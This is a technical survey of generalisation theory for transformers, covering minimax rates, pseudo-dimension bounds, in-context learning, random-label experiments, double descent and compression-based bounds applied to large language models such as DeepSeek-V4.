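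Observations j steps apart are nearly independent when β(j) is small, so m observations are worth roughly m/j independent ones. Up to logarithms, the bound on the excess risk becomes

$$W^{-2s/k} + \frac{j\,W^2}{m} + \frac mj\,\beta(j),$$

where we can choose j as well as W. If β(j) falls exponentially, a logarithmically growing j makes the last term negligible, and the rate is the same as for independent data up to logarithms. If β(j) falls only like $j^{-r}$, then j has to grow like a power of m, and the rate is

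$$m^{-rs/((r+2)s+(r+1)k)}.$$

| Decay of β(j) | Data needed to halve the excess risk (s = 1, k = 8) |
|---|---|
| $j^{-1}$ | 524,288 times as much |
| $j^{-2}$ | 16,384 times |
| $j^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| exponential | 512 times |

For independent observations, Jiao and colleagues set the dependence term to zero, overlooking that neighbouring windows share T − 1 of their T observations. Windows at least T steps apart share none, so the correction worsens the bound by at most a factor of order T, which the constants can absorb.

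Earlier work proved the minimax rate for recurrent ReLU networks, both for independent data and for data whose dependence decays exponentially. The difference between this rate and the one proved for transformers may come entirely from the looser dimension bound for softmax, so it does not show that recurrent networks need less data than transformers.

### Reaching the minimax rate with capped weights

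In *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets*, Lai and Sun (2026) prove that softmax transformers achieve the rate $m^{-2s/(2s+k)}$, up to a factor of (log m)², for every s > 0. They cap the weights and bound the transformer's Lipschitz constant. Covering the space of weights then gives a log covering number of order W, up to logarithmic factors, instead of W².

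The cap can be very loose, because the bound depends on the Lipschitz constant only through its logarithm. For s = 1 and k = 8, the cap allows feedforward weights of order m⁵ (10³⁰ for a million examples) and attention weights of order log m.

We cannot simply add such a cap to the network of Jiao and colleagues. Its single attention head may give different sequences almost identical vectors, and the next layer then needs enormous weights to tell them apart. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of head and calculates the distance it guarantees between these vectors. With n grid points per coordinate, this distance is roughly $\exp(-T^6n^{4k+1})$. For k = 8 and n = 10, the exponent's magnitude exceeds 10³³, so even the logarithm of the weights would be too large for a useful covering bound. The pseudo-dimension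 bound still gives a guarantee for this network.

Lai and Sun avoid the very large weights by using more attention heads. For eight positions of one coordinate each and s = 1, their construction has 26,244 heads in the first attention layer and 19,683 in each of the other seven. The head counts do not grow with m, so they do not affect the rate.

The better rate comes with other conditions too:

- The examples are independent and the noise is Gaussian, whereas Jiao and colleagues allow β-mixing data and a broader class of noise.
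- We have to clip the outputs at a level that depends on the size and smoothness of f*, so we need to know a bound on these in advance.
- The number of feedforward parameters grows no faster than the width, which means that most entries of the large weight matrices must be zero.

In return, the result covers functions with s > 1 and does not require the inputs to have a density.

### How many blocks a transformer needs

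He and colleagues study transformers of fixed width in which only the number of blocks L grows, each block consisting of an attention layer and a feedforward layer. For s ≤ 1, they show that an approximation error of ε requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-k/(4s)}$ blocks and at most on the order of $\varepsilon^{-k/s}$. Ignoring constants, this is between 100 and 100 million blocks for s = 1, k = 8 and ε = 0.1.

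The lower bound comes from bounding the VC dimension on both sides. An argument like the one with bumps shows that it is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-k/s}$. Anthony and Bartlett's theorem on counting operations shows that it is at most of order L⁴, because the numbers of parameters and computing steps are both proportional to L. He et al. measure the approximation error as an average over inputs, which does not control the sign at any particular point, but Haussler's packing bound gives the same order for the pseudo-dimension.

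For regression, the bound of order L⁴ gives the rate $m^{-s/(s+2k)}$. This is slower than the rate of Jiao and colleagues, but much of the gap is avoidable. The construction uses only one attention layer, and the others pass their input on unchanged. If we remove these other layers before training, the number of exponentials no longer grows with L. The version of the theorem that counts exponentials separately then gives a bound of order L², which improves the rate to $m^{-s/(s+k)}$.

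He and colleagues say that earlier bounds for Hölder functions omit the skip connections around feedforward layers. The proof by Jiao and colleagues does include them, using two extra ReLUs per coordinate to cancel the skipped copy of the input.

All three proofs cover softmax attention with ReLU feedforward layers, and none includes layer normalisation. They differ in other respects:

| Proof | Skip connections | Smoothness | Weights | Data to halve the excess risk (s = 1, k = 8) |
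|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | around both kinds of layer | s ≤ 1 | unlimited | 512 times as much |
| Lai and Sun | around attention only | any s > 0 | capped | 32 times |
| He and colleagues | around both kinds of layer | s ≤ 1 | unlimited | 131,072 times |

### In-context learning

Each training example for in-context learning is a whole task, here consisting of n solved cases and one new case. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, study classification, where the transformer predicts the probability of each class. They measure excess risk by a truncated Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities with the true ones given the prompt.

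Liu and colleagues study transformers in which each head selects the position with the highest score, as in hard attention, and multiplies that position's value by the score, instead of using softmax. Region counting therefore applies, as it does for hard attention, and they adapt it to bound the log covering number of a sparse transformer with S non-zero weights. The bound is of order SL² up to logarithms, and L only has to grow logarithmically, so the estimation error is nearly linear in S. This gives the minimax rate $m^{-2s/(2s+k)}$, up to logarithms, if true class probabilities close to zero are sufficiently rare.

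Here k counts every number in the prompt. With two measurements per case, three classes and five solved cases, k = (2 + 3) × (5 + 1) = 30, and for s = 1 halving the excess risk takes 65,536 times as many tasks. Adding solved cases to the prompt makes the rate slower but need not harm prediction, because the excess risk is relative to the best prediction from the same prompt, which improves with more cases. Liu and colleagues also show that ReLU networks without attention reach the same rate, so the result does not explain why transformers might be better at in-context learning.

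The length of the prompt is central to Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, who study regression with softmax transformers. They assume that the inputs lie on or near several smooth surfaces of low dimension within a higher-dimensional space. If surface j has dimension $k_j$ and contains a share $\pi_j$ of the inputs, and f* has smoothness $s_j$ on it, then about $n\pi_j$ of the solved cases are useful there. The best possible squared error is of order

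$$\sum_j \pi_j\,(n\pi_j)^{-2s_j/(2s_j+k_j)}.$$

With constants set to 1 and s = 1, the error is 0.01 for 10,000 cases on one two-dimensional surface, 0.1 if the cases are spread evenly over 100 such surfaces, and 0.16 if the inputs fill an eight-dimensional cube.

Seo and Kim construct a transformer that comes close to this error by estimating the local direction of the surface and then fitting a polynomial along it. They also show that training on enough tasks achieves an error of the same order, provided the optimisation error is small. However, the construction must be given the dimension, the smoothness and the neighbourhood size. It also searches a grid of candidate directions stored in the weights. For two-dimensional surfaces in eight-dimensional space and s = 1, the bound on the number of candidates is of order $n^{20}$, so the network is far too large to build even for short prompts.

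### Universal consistency

A learning method is universally consistent if its excess risk tends to zero for every distribution in which y² has a finite mean, however irregular f* is. No single power of m is a valid rate for all these distributions, because the minimax exponent 2s/(2s + k) tends to zero as s does. In the usual proof of consistency, the network grows with m, fast enough for the approximation error to vanish but slowly enough for d log(m)/m to vanish too.

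Ghosh and colleagues state universal consistency for transformers with softmax attention and ReLUs whose inputs lie in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance. They treat ordinary transformers as the limit of zero curvature. Their proof has several gaps:

- It takes the pseudo-dimension to be at most of order W log U, but nobody has proved such a bound for softmax attention.
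- It counts the parameters of one block, while the approximation step needs an unlimited number of blocks. A class with no limit on the number of blocks comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite.
- It measures the approximation error by volume, which says nothing about distributions concentrated on a set of zero volume.
- It uses the same symbol for the number of tokens and the number of training examples, so the convergence rate it states in terms of tokens is not a rate in m.

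For ordinary transformers with a fixed sequence length and inputs in $[0,1]^k$, the results of Jiao and colleagues can fill these gaps. Their construction with medians approximates any Lipschitz function at every point, and Lipschitz functions come arbitrarily close to any f* in mean square under any distribution. The pseudo-dimension is at most of order W². If W grows like $m^{1/4}$ and the outputs are clipped at log m, the approximation and estimation errors both tend to zero. Ordinary softmax transformers are therefore universally consistent. The hyperbolic version needs a separate argument because its layers also use square roots and logarithms, which Anthony and Bartlett's theorem does not cover.

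## Comparison with the behaviour of trained networks

The consistency argument lets the number of parameters W grow like $m^{1/4}$, which is about 300 for eight billion training examples if the constant is 1. Language models have far more parameters than that, and far too many for the pseudo-dimension bounds to be informative.

### A model with 1.6 trillion parameters

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger one, V4-Pro, has W = 1.6 trillion parameters in L = 61 layers. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, at first in sequences of about 4,000 tokens and later in sequences of up to a million. With T = 4,096, the formula that Yang and colleagues proved for hard attention gives

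$$LW\log_2(TW) = 61 \times 1.6\times10^{12} \times 52.5 \approx 5.1\times 10^{15}.$$

Cutting all 33 trillion tokens into sequences of this length gives about 8.1 billion sequences. The ratio d/m is then about 640,000, so a bound of order √(d/m) on the generalisation gap is about 800, which is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1. Longer sequences make the bound even larger because there are fewer of them, only 33 million at a million tokens each.

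| Model | W | L | Training tokens | LW log₂(TW) | Sequences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 33 trillion | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 billion | 640,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 43 | 32 trillion | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ | 7.8 billion | 78,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, as if it had one layer | 32 billion | 1 | 5.5 trillion | 1.5 × 10¹² | 670 million | 2,300 |

As a cross-check, the last row uses a more conventional model from *Olmo 3* (2025), with sequences of 8,192 tokens. Even if we ignore the model's depth, the formula's value is more than two thousand times the number of sequences.

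These ratios are rough. The formula leaves out constants, and V4 has softmax attention, for which the known upper bounds are much larger. Text sequences are also not independent, since web pages copy one another and a long document can fill several sequences, but DeepSeek packs short documents together, so there may be more documents than sequences. Even if every token were an independent example, the formula would give a value 155 times the number of tokens. Counting 16 bits per weight lowers the limit on the dimension to 26 trillion, which is still about 3,200 times the number of sequences.

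*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity are often vacuous for language models. Yet Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that the actual generalisation gap tends to be extremely small when a model sees its training text only once or a few times.

### Random labels

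In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether the bounds are loose because the functions a network can represent are simpler than its parameter count suggests. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used with the correct labels.

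| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.34% | 50.51% |

Networks trained on random labels had a test accuracy of about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. Training them took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

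Fitting one random labelling gives a lower bound on the VC dimension, although it does not prove that the class can fit every labelling. Grouping the ten categories into two sets of five turns each random label into a fair coin toss. If Inception could produce fewer than 5 per cent of all binary labellings of the images, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of fitting a random one. With 95 per cent confidence, it can therefore produce at least that many. By the counting argument behind the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class shatters at least as many subsets of the images as it produces binary labellings. Only about 5 per cent of all subsets of 50,000 images have 24,800 members or fewer, so the VC dimension is at least about 24,800.

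Zhang and colleagues also give a small network that can fit any labels on any m distinct points with k coordinates. It uses k weights to project the points onto a line where no two coincide. It then applies m ReLUs with staggered thresholds, so that each successive point along the line activates one more unit, and we can set the m output weights one after another to match any targets. The network has 2m + k parameters and a pseudo-dimension of at least m. For 50,000 distinct colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 103,072 parameters are enough to fit any labels.

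Regularisation (discouraging complicated solutions during training) does not explain the good results on true labels. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the idea that training effectively searches a much simpler class. If it did, the network would have had a high training error on random labels, since a simple class cannot fit them.

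Inception's generalisation gap was 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones, with the same class, images and m. Any bound that depends only on the class and m is the same for both, so it must be at least 90 points for the true labels too. The experiment thus rules out the pseudo-dimension as an explanation of why networks do well on photographs. It does not contradict the theory, which concerns how many examples suffice for every distribution, including those with random labels. The matching lower bounds hold for every learning procedure, but only on the worst distribution, so a large dimension is compatible with good results on data whose labels follow a learnable pattern.

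### Double descent

A generalisation bound can grow with W even when test error falls. In many experiments, test error rises as a model approaches the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit the training data perfectly, and falls again beyond it. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) credits the discovery of this pattern, called double descent, to Mikhail Belkin and colleagues. It reports that the lowest error often occurs beyond the threshold and that noisier labels make the peak higher.

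In linear regression we can calculate the whole curve. Suppose there are m = 100 examples with k independent standard normal inputs. The target is a linear function whose weight vector has squared length 4, plus noise of variance 1. If several weight vectors fit the data equally well, we choose the shortest, which is what gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. The expected excess risk under squared loss is

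$$\frac{k}{m-k-1} \;\text{ for } k<m-1, \qquad 4\Big(1-\frac mk\Big)+\frac{m}{k-m-1}\;\text{ for } k>m+1 .$$

| Inputs k | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak to variance. Near k = m, the model has just enough freedom to fit the sample, so a little noise can force very large weights. When k exceeds m, many weight vectors fit the data, and the shortest of them is much less sensitive to noise. The pseudo-dimension equals k whichever weight vector we choose, so the bound keeps growing while the error falls.

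Small models still have the lowest error in this example. The error rises again between k = 200 and k = 1,000, and at k = 1,000 it is almost as high as the 4.0 we would get by always predicting zero. Double descent therefore does not mean that larger models always generalise better.

Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted also show the pattern in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022). The training loss changes sharply around each training image at the interpolation threshold, and more smoothly in wider networks.

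Double descent does not contradict the theory, because an upper bound can rise while the error falls. It does show that a model with a larger bound need not perform worse. A measure that predicts the curve has to depend on the training procedure as well as the class. One candidate is effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a procedure can fit almost perfectly. An informal hypothesis in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) is that raising this number lowers the test error when the number is well below or well above m, but can increase the error when it is near m. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous results for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but no complete theory for deep networks.

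### Restricting the class to what training finds

Training reaches only a small part of the class, and norm-based bounds are one attempt to prove uniform convergence for that part alone. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested some of these bounds on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. When the networks trained on one example at a time, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$ as m grew, but the bounds increased at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$ because the trained weights moved further from their starting values. A parameter-count bound, by contrast, shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The norm-based bounds behaved better with larger batches.

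Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no choice of a smaller class can help. The label y is 1 or −1, and each input has two parts. The first part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part, z, is independent of the label and consists of D independent normal coordinates, with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs multiplied by their labels. This gives weights of 2mu for the first part and $\sum_i y_i z_i$ for the second.

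Let D = 1,000m. The classifier's output, whose sign is the prediction, depends on the kind of example:

- On a new example, the first part contributes 4y. The second part adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1, so the sign is wrong in fewer than one case in 20,000.
- On a training example, the second part also matches its own copy in the weights. This adds about 32y, for a total of roughly 36y.
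- On a training example with z replaced by −z, the match has the opposite sign. The output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, which is wrong.

For nearly every training sample S, there is a second sample S′, with the sign of every z reversed, on which the classifier trained on S is always wrong. Because z and −z are equally likely, S′ has the same distribution as S. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every function in the class. The probability that it fails on S or S′ is at most 2δ, so if δ is at most ¼, it holds on both for at least half of all samples S. For such a pair, the classifier trained on S has a risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on S′. The uniform bound is therefore nearly 1, even though the class contains only classifiers that training finds, and almost all of them are accurate.

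Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label. The network misclassified all of these moved points, although its test error fell like $m^{-0.5}$.

The result concerns only two-sided bounds. In the example, the empirical risk on S′ is much higher than the true risk, so the gap is in the harmless direction. A one-sided bound on how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk would be trivially small for the same class, because all its members have small risks. But we would already need to know that those risks are small, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are in effect two-sided. They also do not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit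 regularisation. In the linear example, setting the weights on z to zero gives an accurate classifier with few parameters and a good bound, although that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

The linear class has a pseudo-dimension of more than 1,000m, so its bound was already vacuous. The new finding is that we cannot always make such a bound non-vacuous by discarding functions that training never reaches.

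### Guarantees from short descriptions

The bounds that give useful numbers for large models depend on the particular function that training returns. They start from the same union bound as for a finite class, but divide the failure probability δ unequally among the functions.

Before seeing the data, we fix a code that describes each function h by a string of |h| bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. The numbers $2^{-|h|}$ then add up to at most 1, so we can allow each function a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-|h|}$. For losses in [0, B], Hoeffding's inequality gives, for all functions at once,

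$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + B\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea by replacing the code with a prior probability distribution over functions, chosen in advance. The bound grows with the distance between this prior and the distribution that training produces.

With 50,000 images, δ = 0.05 and a function that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the error rate is at most 26 percentage points above the training error. For Inception's 1.65 million weights at 16 bits each, the last term is about 13.5, so the bound is vacuous unless the network can be compressed to far fewer bits. The formula can also give different bounds for true and random labels. For nearly all random yes/no labellings of m images, a function that fits the labels takes about m bits to describe, because anyone with the images could recover the labels from the description. The last term is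 then at least about 0.59, which exceeds the actual gap of 0.5.

For language models, treating documents as the examples leaves m too small. According to Finzi and colleagues, modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and compressing a model enough for a useful bound ruins its performance. Later bounds therefore use tokens. They bound the average, over the contexts in the training text, of the expected loss when the next token is redrawn from the distribution of real text. The tokens need not be independent, because the difference between each token's loss and its expected value has mean zero given the preceding text. However, this average does not measure the loss on new documents or whether the model's answers are correct.

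In Finzi and colleagues' bound, as Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate it,

$$R \le \hat R + c\ln V + (\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt c, \qquad c \approx \frac{|h|\ln 2}{\text{number of training tokens}},$$

where V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. The loss is in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. The guarantee is for a slightly smoothed model that never gives any token zero probability.

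Finzi and colleagues give an example with V = 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats per token, including 0.1 for the accuracy lost by rounding the weights. The training loss is around 2 nats, while random guessing gives a loss of about 11. They also evaluated the bound on the Pythia models at four bits per parameter, leaving out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it no longer worked after rounding. The bound improved with model size.

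We can apply the formula to DeepSeek-V4-Pro if we assume that a four-bit copy would keep its training loss and that its 33 trillion training tokens contain no repeats. With V = 128,000, c is 0.134, and the gap is at most about 2.1 nats plus a small term for Σ. Random guessing gives a loss of 11.8 nats. So a bound of this kind could be informative for a model whose pseudo-dimension bound is hundreds of times too large.

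Qiu and colleagues reduce the code length further by describing the training process instead of the weights. A student model proposes samples of text, and a teacher model that trains on real data selects one for the student to learn from. The code records only these selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training without the teacher. For models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter, and fewer for larger models.

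For a model with 247 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time, the generalisation gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats per character, while guessing randomly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.6. With the training data fixed at two billion characters, the bound on the loss falls from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grows from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues also tested models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary tokens. Their bounds were better than those obtained from four-bit weights, even assuming that rounding to four bits doesn't reduce accuracy. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model was memorising.

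These guarantees apply to the student but not the teacher. The bound requires only that the code exists. Producing it would take impractically long, but Qiu and colleagues can calculate its approximate length without doing so. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments show that a model contains little information per training token but don't explain why it does.

The same method works for smaller changes to a trained model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change in the weights during further training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The starting model adds nothing to the code length because it was fixed before the new data arrived. If we only choose a prompt, the code is even shorter. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 312 bits, which limits the gap in error rate to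 33 percentage points with 1,000 examples, but with 100 examples the bound is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* addresses such small samples with more informative priors. If such a prior encoded the chosen prompt in 60 bits, 100 examples would limit the gap to 47 points.
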